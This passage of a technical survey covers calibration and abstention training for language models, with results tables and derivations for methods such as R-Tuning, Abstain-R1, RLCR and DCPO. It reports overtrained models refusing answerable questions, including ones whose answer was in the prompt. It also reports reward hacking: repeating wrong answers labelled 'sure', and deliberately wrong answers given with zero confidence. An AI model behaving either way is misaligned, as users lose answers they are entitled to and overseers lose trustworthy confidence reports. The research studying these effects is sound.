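Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own answers and rewards the better ones. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, had a model write ten answers to each question, each followed by "sure" or "unsure", and grouped the answers by meaning. An answer earned the confidence reward in either of two cases:

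- At least five of the ten answers shared its meaning, and the model said "sure".
- Fewer than five shared its meaning, and the model said "unsure".

Each answer gets its own confidence target, whereas earlier methods gave the whole question one uncertainty score. The model could earn the confidence reward by repeating the same wrong answer and labeling it "sure", so the researchers added a separate reward for correct answers.

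Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B were trained on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, and tested on other question sets. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, with "unsure" answers counted as refusals. The middle method also uses reinforcement learning but sorts whole questions by semantic entropy.

| Model and test | Original | R-Tuning | Reward based on whole questions | Reward for each answer |
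|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 68.4 | 26.3 | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| Llama, NQ | 37.1 | 10.8 | 13.0 | 21.7 |
| Llama, SciQ | 65.3 | 14.6 | 46.4 | 52.4 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 51.7 | 15.1 | 41.6 | 51.3 |
| Qwen, NQ | 27.6 | 4.5 | 14.2 | 20.4 |
| Qwen, SciQ | 68.8 | 19.9 | 57.3 | 58.0 |

With R-Tuning, the models lost more than half of their right answers on every unfamiliar test, but only 17–28% on Pararel itself. The tendency to decline carried over to new questions, as Zhang and colleagues had found, but it was far too strong. Rewarding each answer separately preserved many more right answers, although Llama still lost 41% of its right answers on NQ. Because the model writes its answer before saying "unsure", some of the lost answers may still be in its output.

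A reward can also directly discourage needless refusals. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture of answerable questions and unanswerable ones, such as questions missing a necessary fact. For answerable questions, the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for "I don't know". For unanswerable questions, it was 0.3 for declining to answer, 1 for declining and correctly explaining what was missing, and 0 for any other response.

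Suppose the model thinks a question is answerable with probability *q*, and that it would answer an answerable question correctly with probability *p*. If *c* is its expected reward for declining an unanswerable question, declining pays better than answering only when:

$$(1-q)\,c - q > q\,p, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \frac{c}{1+p+c}$$

Even if the model has no chance of answering correctly and would certainly explain what is missing, it should decline only if *q* is below 1/2. If it is sure the question has an answer, it should always guess, because a wrong answer is penalized less than a refusal. This reward therefore teaches the model to recognize unanswerable questions, but not to say when it cannot recall a fact.

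### Testing the tuned models on Minecraft

In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested whether models trained to decline can tell which questions they have enough information to answer. They wrote 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. Of these, 700 can be answered from documentation dated before April 2025. The other 300, such as how much protection copper horse armour gives, are about later additions to the game. For each question, the models received five passages from the older documentation and could also use their own knowledge.

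The benchmark counts a refusal as correct only if the model states that it lacks the information. Saying that copper horse armour does not exist counts as a failure, because the model lacks the information to support that claim. A second measure, the attempt rate, is the share of answerable questions that a model tries to answer.

The researchers compared three models trained to decline questions with the models they were built from. All three declined more unanswerable questions but attempted fewer answerable ones. Trust-Align, a training method for models that answer from documents, raised correct refusals from 35.7% to 89.3% in a 3-billion-parameter model, but this model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. The other two were a 7-billion-parameter Trust-Align model and Abstain-R1. For Abstain-R1, the prompt had changed as well as the training.

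The comparison is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align, which trains models for the stricter task of answering only from the supplied documents. This could justify declining when the passages lack the answer. However, the search found the passage containing the answer for 91% of the 700 answerable questions. The 3-billion-parameter model declined about 395 of them, and at most 63 of those can have lacked the passage. It therefore declined at least 330 questions even though the answer was in its prompt, so forgetting cannot explain those refusals.

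Thakur and colleagues conclude that this training moves models along the trade-off between declining unanswerable questions and attempting answerable ones, without improving on it. Supplying documents often improved both. Across 40 combinations of other models and settings, the average share of unanswerable questions correctly declined rose from 17% without documents to 56% with them, and in 33 of the 40 the model also attempted more of the answerable questions. Gemma 4 31B, which is much larger than the Trust-Align models, correctly declined 83% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 96% of the answerable ones.

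## Supervised training that restores calibration

Models trained to decline questions decline some that they would have answered correctly. Another approach keeps the model answering every question and retrains it until its confidence matches its accuracy. The overconfidence it targets comes largely from instruction tuning, which also makes models more accurate, so reducing the overconfidence might also reduce accuracy.

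### What instruction tuning trades

The 3.7-point gain in accuracy and 13-point rise in expected calibration error (ECE) that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found on MMLU are averages over six models, which differed widely:

| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | ECE, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 68.8% | 0.066 → 0.118 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 78.6% | 0.057 → 0.080 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 0.043 → 0.240 |
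| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 82.1% | 0.040 → 0.113 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 57.0% | 0.062 → 0.384 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.4% | 0.103 → 0.223 |

Llama 3.1 70B gained twice as much accuracy as Qwen3 4B, but its calibration error rose only about a ninth as much, so a given gain in accuracy does not always raise calibration error by the same amount.

Changing the prompt removes some of the overconfidence without any training. The models were more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it presented it as the user's. Attributing the answer to the user lowered ECE by an average of 10 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 26 for verbal ratings such as "very high". Accuracy doesn't change, because the answer is already in the prompt.

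### A threshold for perfect calibration

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to preference alignment, the stage of instruction tuning in which a model learns which of two replies people preferred. If 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B, a calibrated model would favour A by 70 to 30. Aligned models tend to favour A almost exclusively, a pattern called preference collapse. The researchers suggest this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the models put nearly all their probability on one answer whether or not it is right.

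They then ask how well calibrated a model can be at a given accuracy. Their reference point is a target model, defined as the most accurate model with an ECE of zero. The target calibration error (TCE) measures how far another model's probabilities are from the target's:

$$\text{TCE} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bigl|p_j^*(x) - \hat{p}_j(x)\bigr|$$

Here *k* is the number of answer options, *p̂<sub>j</sub>* is the model's probability for option *j*, and *p<sub>j</sub>*\* is the target probability for that option. A model's ECE, averaged over the options, cannot exceed its TCE.

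Let *a*\* be the target's accuracy. Xiao and colleagues prove that for any accuracy *a*, some model with that accuracy has a TCE of at most 2|*a*\* − *a*|. They also prove that every model with that accuracy has a TCE of at least *C*|*a*\* − *a*|, where *C* is a constant between 0 and 1 whose value they do not specify. For example, if the target gets 60% right, some model that gets 50% right has a TCE of at most 0.2.

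When a model's accuracy is below the target's, it is in the calibratable regime and can reach zero expected calibration error (ECE) without losing accuracy. Above the target's accuracy, in the non-calibratable regime, some calibration error must remain.

The claim about the non-calibratable regime holds only because of how the target is defined. A model that keeps all its answers but always states its average accuracy, as in the earlier worked example, has an ECE of zero at any accuracy above chance. If the definition allows such uninformative models, the threshold rises to the accuracy of the best available model, and no available model exceeds it.

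The bounds also assume that a model can represent any set of probabilities. If that were true, the target would be a model that gives every right answer a probability of 100%. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the threshold depends on what current architectures and training methods can achieve, and they do not determine its value. The theory also doesn't establish how large the error above the threshold must be, because the lower bound applies to TCE and not to ECE.

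### Retraining four aligned models

For models in the calibratable regime, the researchers use calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), which trains the model on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct letter and, despite the method's name, has no calibration term.

This loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Raising the right answer's probability from 2% to 20% lowers the loss by 2.3, while raising it from 90% to 99% lowers the loss by only 0.1. Among questions that look alike to the model, the average loss is lowest when the probability equals the share the model gets right. The training therefore improves calibration unless the model starts to memorize the questions.

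The regularized version (RCFT) also trains the model to predict the text of the questions, which raises accuracy, and adds a penalty for miscalibration. Each pass through the data has three steps:

1. Sort the training questions into bins by the model's confidence in its top answer.
2. Measure the share of right answers in each bin.
3. Penalize the squared difference between the model's confidence and that share, with similar targets for the other options.

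The table gives accuracy first and ECE second. "Trained" means new questions from the three training sources, and ARC is a set of science questions not used in training. Temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged.

| Model, test | Aligned model | Temperature scaling (ECE) | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu, trained | 62.3%, 0.195 | 0.113 | 64.1%, 0.024 | 83.4%, 0.090 |
| Vicuna 7B, trained | 43.4%, 0.142 | 0.060 | 44.8%, 0.038 | 60.2%, 0.047 |
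| Olmo 2 7B, trained | 62.1%, 0.156 | 0.067 | 66.1%, 0.054 | 85.1%, 0.099 |
| Mistral 7B, trained | 63.3%, 0.201 | 0.080 | 65.1%, 0.065 | 83.0%, 0.098 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu, ARC | 78.1%, 0.121 | 0.068 | 80.0%, 0.069 | 79.9%, 0.081 |
| Vicuna 7B, ARC | 52.3%, 0.085 | 0.022 | 61.7%, 0.033 | 60.4%, 0.067 |
| Olmo 2 7B, ARC | 66.4%, 0.133 | 0.116 | 70.9%, 0.023 | 71.0%, 0.078 |
| Mistral 7B, ARC | 75.7%, 0.132 | 0.099 | 78.6%, 0.042 | 77.7%, 0.073 |

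CFT lowered calibration error in all eight comparisons, and accuracy rose each time, by 1.4 to 9.4 points, so removing much of these models' overconfidence did not reduce their overall accuracy. It is less clear what the higher accuracy shows about the models' knowledge. The paper's main text attributes the rise to newly learned facts, while its appendix describes CFT as teaching patterns rather than knowledge. The scores are also totals on multiple-choice tests, so gains on some questions could hide losses on others.

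CFT's advantage over temperature scaling is less certain. CFT had the lower calibration error in six of the eight comparisons with ten bins and in five of the eight with 14 bins. Some scores changed a great deal when the researchers recomputed them. For example, Olmo 2's error on ARC after temperature scaling fell from 0.116 to 0.027.

RCFT raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points on the trained subjects, but on ARC it did no better than CFT. The extra gain may come more from similarities between the training and test questions than from generally useful knowledge.

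Xiao and colleagues also varied the weight of RCFT's calibration penalty, again with accuracy first and ECE second:

| Model | No penalty | Weight 1 | Weight 1.8 | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 89.6%, 0.088 | 83.4%, 0.090 | 43.7%, 0.018 | 24.8%, 0.000 |
| Vicuna 7B | 83.2%, 0.122 | 60.2%, 0.047 | 38.8%, 0.105 | 22.9%, 0.013 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 88.5%, 0.100 | 85.1%, 0.099 | 49.0%, 0.004 | 27.7%, 0.003 |
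| Mistral 7B | 90.9%, 0.098 | 83.0%, 0.098 | 42.2%, 0.037 | 26.7%, 0.002 |

The researchers recommend a weight of 1 to balance accuracy and calibration, but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 23 points. It clearly improved calibration only in Vicuna and barely improved it in the other three models. This looks like a weakness of the penalty and is poor evidence that the trade-off is unavoidable. Temperature scaling could have adjusted the unpenalized models' confidence without changing their 83–91% accuracy.

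With the penalty alone, accuracy fell to about 25%, the level of guessing. The models could have reduced the penalty just as much by keeping their answers and always stating their average accuracy as their confidence, but the loss did not reward that solution more than guessing.

### Label smoothing

Calibration can also be protected during instruction tuning, before the model becomes overconfident. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, did this by changing the training targets. Normally the target is 100% for the correct next token, so the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain. Label smoothing moves a small share β of the target to the whole vocabulary of *K* tokens:

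$$t_k = (1-\beta)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

The first term applies only to the correct token *y*. With β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the correct token has a probability of just over 90%, and any higher probability increases the loss. The smoothing treats all wrong tokens alike.

The researchers tuned three models on three instruction datasets, with and without smoothing. These are the MMLU results, with accuracy first and ECE second:

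| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, plain | 57.9%, 0.134 | 63.8%, 0.113 | 52.8%, 0.343 |
| Alpaca, smoothed | 59.0%, 0.094 | 63.6%, 0.073 | 53.2%, 0.125 |
| Tulu 3, plain | 60.0%, 0.096 | 65.1%, 0.050 | 53.3%, 0.341 |
| Tulu 3, smoothed | 60.3%, 0.028 | 64.6%, 0.012 | 53.1%, 0.020 |
| OpenHermes, plain | 60.2%, 0.071 | 65.4%, 0.038 | 54.1%, 0.353 |
| OpenHermes, smoothed | 60.2%, 0.014 | 64.6%, 0.016 | 54.2%, 0.016 |

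Smoothing lowered calibration error every time and changed MMLU accuracy by 0.02 points on average. On a common-sense test and a school science test, accuracy changed by at most about a point and calibration always improved. Mistral and Gemma have identical common-sense figures after Alpaca tuning, so one set looks like a copying error.

The benefit was smaller in the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Huang and colleagues explain this with a lower bound on the entropy of a model's output. The bound rises with the size of the vocabulary and falls as the activation vectors get longer, so a small model with a large vocabulary may be unable to become very confident. Smoothing then has little overconfidence to prevent. This explanation can't hold for all small models, though, because Gemma 3 4B also has a large vocabulary and became the most overconfident of the six models that Sanz-Guerrero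 and colleagues tested.

Label smoothing worked much less well on models that had already been aligned. When Xiao and colleagues tried it as a baseline, Llama's calibration error on the subjects used in training fell only from 0.195 to 0.190. Accuracy on ARC fell by 7 points in Llama, 6 in Mistral and 2 in Olmo 2, though it rose by 5 in Vicuna. The two studies used different training data, so applying label smoothing after alignment may not be the only reason for the difference.

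### Training a model to state a percentage

CFT and label smoothing adjust token confidence. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to write a calibrated number after each answer. They built the training examples in four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each question and find the most common one.
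2. Calculate the share of samples that agree with it.
3. Look up how often the most common answer is right among all questions with the same level of agreement.
4. Fine-tune the model to give its most common answer, followed by that accuracy as its confidence.

On MMLU-Pro, for example, agreement of eight out of ten might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%, so the model learns to state about 0.35. The researchers also added a little random noise to each number. With the noise, GPT-4.1-mini used 81 different confidence values on TriviaQA, up from 12 without it.

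Like the hedging method of Eikema and colleagues, this method trains the model on its own answers, but its third step corrects for wrong answers that the model gives consistently. Calibration error after training was 0.04 to 0.08 with this step, and 0.23 to 0.40 when the researchers skipped it and used raw agreement as the target. Discrimination was about the same either way.

The next table shows the models before and after training on a mixture of MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA. The last three tests in the table were not part of the training.

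| Test | GPT accuracy | GPT ECE | GPT AUROC | Llama accuracy | Llama ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 30% → 33% | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 38% → 43% | 0.54 → 0.06 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 21% → 20% | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.53 → 0.77 | 30% → 26% | 0.66 → 0.05 |
| TriviaQA | 49% → 48% | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.86 | 64% → 67% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA | 81% → 78% | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 80% → 82% | 0.08 → 0.18 |
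| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 69% → 68% | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 62% → 62% | 0.27 → 0.09 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58% → 62% | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 | 56% → 52% | 0.34 → 0.08 |

Accuracy changed little on trivia, the closest of these tests to plain factual recall. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini on each subject separately, its average accuracy on the same subjects rose by 1 point, which was not statistically significant. They do not report how many individual answers changed. Some probably did, because training on the most common of ten answers should make the model less likely to give an unusual one. The same effect could explain the gains on MMLU-Pro.

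The models do better on ordinary questions than their errors before training suggest, because Steyvers and colleagues made the test sets harder by removing many questions on which all ten samples agreed. GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer was right on 54% of all MMLU-Pro questions but only 31% of those in the test set.

Calibration improved less on unfamiliar subjects and worsened on TruthfulQA in both models. The models got most of the training questions wrong but about 80% of TruthfulQA right, so they may have learned to state low confidence too readily.

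Training on a single subject could also reduce accuracy on others. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 21% to 6% after training only on TriviaQA. GSM8K tests arithmetic more than stored facts, and training on the mixture avoided the drop, so the model may have changed how it handled maths questions without losing any knowledge.

The skill did not carry over to a closely related task either. Models trained to state a percentage were no better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to get right, and training on that choice did not improve the percentages. The training seems to have taught the models how to express an estimate in one format, since a better general internal estimate of correctness should have helped with both tasks. Training on both tasks together improved GPT-4.1-mini on both, but it left Llama slightly worse at comparing questions than training on comparisons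 alone did.

### When accuracy and calibration rise together

Fine-tuning for one task can greatly improve both measures. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (November 2026), Schwager, Münker and colleagues trained two models on 57,185 examples to predict whether a reader of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, given the reader's earlier reactions. They tested the models on readers who were not in the training data.

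| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B, before | 49.1% | 0.165 | 0.613 | 0.281 |
| Ministral 3 3B, after | 70.9% | 0.0087 | 0.760 | 0.188 |
| Ministral 3 8B, before | 53.6% | 0.200 | 0.587 | 0.294 |
| Ministral 3 8B, after | 75.8% | 0.0056 | 0.825 | 0.162 |

The AUROC here measures how well the models' probabilities separate likes from dislikes. The tuned 8B model achieved its low calibration error with confidence that varied from case to case. Its Brier score of 0.162 implies a standard deviation in confidence of about 15 points, whereas a model with 75.8% accuracy and a constant confidence of 75.8% would score 0.183.

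Both measures could rise because the untuned model did so badly. About 61% of the reactions in the data were likes, so always predicting "like" would have beaten that model. The 8B model's accuracy rose to match its average confidence, which the published figures imply was 74% before training and 75% after.

It also helped that the test cases closely resembled the training cases, so confidence learned on one set suited the other. The models saw each example only once, which limited memorization, and readers' reactions are too unpredictable for a model to learn near-certainty. CFT also succeeded on test questions like those in its training data. But Schwager and colleagues tested only the new task, predicting likes, which requires little recall of facts, so their result cannot show whether the models kept their existing knowledge.

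Fine-tuning a model on one task can worsen its accuracy and calibration on others. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on facts about 200 invented writers. Its accuracy on questions about these writers rose from 53.5% to 83.5%, but fell by 19.6 points on MMLU and 13.9 points on TruthfulQA. The Brier score of its stated confidence on TruthfulQA worsened by 14.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

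The researchers reduced the damage by taking smaller training steps when the loss was high, setting the learning rate in proportion to one over the square root of the loss. The model learned the new facts almost as well (83.3%), and the drops in accuracy shrank to 0.8 points on MMLU and 2.6 on TruthfulQA. The Brier score still worsened by 9.1 points. The remaining drop in accuracy probably explains little of that, so the model's stated confidence had become less reliable even though it still gave most of its old answers.

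## Reinforcement learning with joint and separate confidence rewards

Supervised training teaches a model from examples chosen in advance. Models that write out long reasoning usually also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards their better attempts. This raises accuracy on maths and code but tends to leave the models overconfident.

Two papers disagree about how much correcting the overconfidence during this training reduces accuracy. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) combined correctness and calibration in one reward, with almost no loss of accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two goals conflict, so it rewards each separately.

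### Why rewarding only correctness breeds overconfidence

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a response a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and the algorithm compares each response's reward *R<sub>i</sub>* with the group's average:

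$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

The result *A<sub>i</sub>* is called the advantage, and σ<sub>R</sub> is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens of other responses less likely.

This reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a wrong answer earns the same reward whether the model states 10% or 100% confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, and when asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, it named the wrong scientist with a stated confidence of 100%.

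Token confidence rises for a different reason, which is that a model earns more reward by always giving its first choice. Suppose that on a set of similar questions the first choice is right 60% of the time and the second choice 40%. If the model picks between them at random, giving the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always gives the first, it is right 60% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the probability of the first choice towards 100%, although that answer is right only 60% of the time.

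Ma and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's average token confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during GRPO training. They also offer a proof that the best strategy puts all the probability on a single response, but this conclusion is too strong because any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward.

ECE can fall even as a model becomes more certain, if its accuracy also rises. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, so ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 even though the model had become more certain. On six other tests, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

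### Supervised and reinforcement training compared

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained the same models with joint and with separate confidence rewards. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and two training sets of 500 examples each. One set came from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and the other from an OpenAI content moderation dataset, where the model decides whether a prompt is safe. They tested the same two skills on OpenBookQA and XSTest, which were not used in training.

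Supervised training used the same loss as the calibration-aware fine-tuning described earlier. This loss rewards the model for putting probability on the correct option. Confidence was the probability of the token that names the chosen option. The table gives accuracy and ECE, averaged over the three model sizes. The last column shows the paper's own method.

| Test | Original | Supervised | GRPO | Calibration-aware GRPO |
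|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 75.0%, 0.226 | 76.3%, 0.074 | 79.8%, 0.187 | 78.4%, 0.131 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.3%, 0.123 | 86.9%, 0.046 | 91.1%, 0.077 | 92.5%, 0.030 |
| OpenAI moderation | 79.4%, 0.193 | 86.5%, 0.042 | 88.5%, 0.113 | 88.9%, 0.076 |
| XSTest | 79.8%, 0.189 | 83.0%, 0.090 | 84.6%, 0.153 | 85.4%, 0.103 |

GRPO models were about 3 points more accurate than supervised models, but their calibration error was about twice as high. These differences may not come from the training method alone, because only the GRPO models reasoned before answering.

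The reasoning seems to matter a great deal. When Yaldiz and colleagues drew 64 responses with reasoning per question from the untrained models, the option token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of them. They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that had reached a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92–100% of cases, again with near certainty. When the model names an option, it is only copying the conclusion of its reasoning, so the token's probability shows little of any earlier doubt. Reinforcement learning also has almost no responses with lower confidence to reinforce.

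Their method therefore changes the option token directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y_d)$$

GRPO now trains every token except the option token *y<sub>d</sub>*, which has its own cross-entropy loss. If the answer is right, the target gives that option a probability of 100%. If it is wrong, the target gives every option the same probability, so the model learns to be unsure without learning to contradict its reasoning.

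This lowered calibration error below that of GRPO in all 12 combinations of model and test. On CommonsenseQA, the test closest to general knowledge, accuracy fell by 2.7 points in the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.4 points in the largest. In the other combinations, accuracy stayed within half a point of GRPO's or rose.

The targets leave the model somewhat overconfident. If it is right in a share *a* of cases that look alike to it, and there are *K* options, the loss is lowest when it gives its chosen option a probability of *a* + (1 − *a*)/*K*. If the model is right 80% of the time when choosing between "safe" and "unsafe", that probability is 90%.

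### One reward for correctness and calibration

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, discusses what could be wrong with its answer and then states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is correctness minus a Brier penalty:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

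A model could still avoid the penalty with deliberately wrong answers and 0% confidence, as noted earlier. To see why this doesn't pay, take an answer that has a chance *p* of being right. Its expected reward is:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence *q* equals *p*, the answer's true chance of being right. The expected reward is then *p*², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. The best strategy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance of being right, as Damani and colleagues prove.

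The proof also covers other bounded penalties of this kind, but not the logarithmic score, which grows without limit. With that penalty, a model that is less than about 65% sure of its best answer gets more reward by giving a wrong one with 0% confidence. In a small guessing game, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty did this almost every time and got nothing right, while one trained with the Brier penalty got 34% right. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version's accuracy did not collapse but was somewhat lower than the Brier version's (59.5% against 62.1%).

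The guarantee describes the best possible strategy. Experiments are needed to show whether training finds that strategy and how many right answers the model loses during training.

### RLCR on factual questions

The main experiments compare RLCR with plain RLVR in Qwen2.5-7B. One pair of models trained on a version of HotpotQA in which many questions lacked paragraphs needed for the answer, and another pair trained on maths problems. Unlike HotpotQA, SimpleQA and TriviaQA supply no documents. The table gives accuracy and ECE:

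| Trained on | Tested on | Original | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | SimpleQA | 13.5%, 0.81 | 12.4%, 0.88 | 12.1%, 0.34 |
| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | 57.8%, 0.37 | 62.2%, 0.38 | 60.8%, 0.06 |
| Maths | Three maths tests | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Maths | SimpleQA | 13.5%, 0.81 | 15.2%, 0.84 | 12.0%, 0.54 |
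| Maths | TriviaQA | 57.8%, 0.37 | 58.3%, 0.43 | 61.0%, 0.10 |

After HotpotQA training, RLCR scored slightly lower than RLVR on both factual tests, but the differences are within the margins of error, which are about 1 point for SimpleQA and 2 for TriviaQA. After maths training, RLCR lost 3.2 points on SimpleQA, or about 140 of the test's 4,326 questions, which is more than chance would explain, but it gained 2.7 points on TriviaQA. These results don't show a consistent loss of factual accuracy, although the drop on SimpleQA, which tests more obscure facts, is some reason for caution.

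After training on HotpotQA, the RLCR model gave more reliable confidence on TriviaQA than on SimpleQA. On TriviaQA its Brier score was 0.20, better than the 0.24 it would have got by stating its average accuracy every time. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, the model was still overconfident, and its score of 0.24 was far worse than the 0.11 it would have got by stating its average accuracy there.

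Damani and colleagues also tested a variant in which the model had a short round of supervised training on 500 examples before maths training with RLCR. Its accuracy on five non-maths tests was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. Most of this drop came from misreported answers rather than forgetting. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that told it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

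### The proof of a gradient conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that a joint reward must cost accuracy because the two goals require opposite changes to the model. Their proof concerns a single question. Let *R*(*y*) be 1 if response *y* is right and 0 if not, let *φ*(*y*) be the confidence attached to it, and let *g*(*y*) be the gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to the weights. The directions that raise average accuracy and average confidence fastest are then:

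$$\nabla \text{Acc} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(R - \mathbb{E}R)\,g\bigr], \qquad \nabla \text{Conf} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\varphi - \mathbb{E}\varphi)\,g\bigr]$$

An overconfident model should lower its confidence, so the calibration gradient is −ℓ′∇Conf, where ℓ′ is positive. To compare the two directions, the proof uses an inner product weighted by the inverse of the Fisher matrix *F* = 𝔼[*gg*ᵀ], which adjusts for how strongly each weight affects the output. The result is:

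$$\langle \nabla \text{Acc},\, \nabla \text{Cal} \rangle_{F^{-1}} = -\ell'\,\text{Cov}(R, \varphi)$$

If right answers tend to come with higher confidence, the covariance is positive and the inner product is negative. A step that improves calibration then reduces accuracy, because the model can lower its average confidence by giving fewer of its confident responses, which are more often right.

The last step is exact only if training can change the probability of each response independently. A more serious limitation is that the calibration gradient treats accuracy as fixed, when raising accuracy can also improve calibration. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and states 95% confidence when right and 85% when wrong. Its average confidence is 89%, which is 49 points above its accuracy. If it learns to answer correctly 50% of the time, its average confidence rises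 only to 90%, and the gap shrinks to 40 points.

The same is true in general. If the calibration loss is the squared gap and accuracy can move, the inner product becomes:

$$2\,(\text{Conf} - \text{Acc})\,\bigl(\text{Var}(R) - \text{Cov}(R, \varphi)\bigr)$$

For an overconfident model, this is never negative, because the covariance between correctness and a confidence between 0 and 1 cannot exceed the variance of correctness. The conflict in the proof therefore depends on holding the accuracy target fixed.

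In RLCR, the incentive to answer correctly varies with the model's stated confidence, because each response's confidence is scored against that response's own outcome. At a stated confidence *q*, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*², a difference of 2*q*. In plain RLVR the difference is always 1. The Brier penalty thus strengthens the incentive to be right when the model states more than 50% confidence and weakens it below that. A model trained with RLCR may therefore learn more slowly on problems it rarely solves. This would be consistent with a loss of accuracy on very hard tests, but no experiment has isolated the effect.

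### When the confidence penalty has no effect

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can remove this difference. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a group contains only two different rewards, the advantages depend on how many responses got each reward, not on how far apart the rewards are. If six of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73, however large the penalty for being wrong.

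So if every response in a group states the same confidence, RLCR with standard GRPO gives the same advantages as rewarding correctness alone. Damani and colleagues left out the division by the group's standard deviation, which preserves the size of the penalty. But even then, the model has to state different confidences before training can favour the better ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that a model trained this way learns only from confidence values it already produces.

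*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in Qwen3-14B, trained on TriviaQA questions with an RLCR-style reward for 437 steps. Average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81% without a clear trend. The runs were only lightly tuned, so the result shows that the method can fail but doesn't show that it usually does.

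### Separate rewards and masked gradients

The method of Ma and colleagues, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), has the model write its reasoning and answer first and a confidence number after them. The answer earns 1 or 0 for correctness. The confidence earns a reward that falls with its distance from a target:

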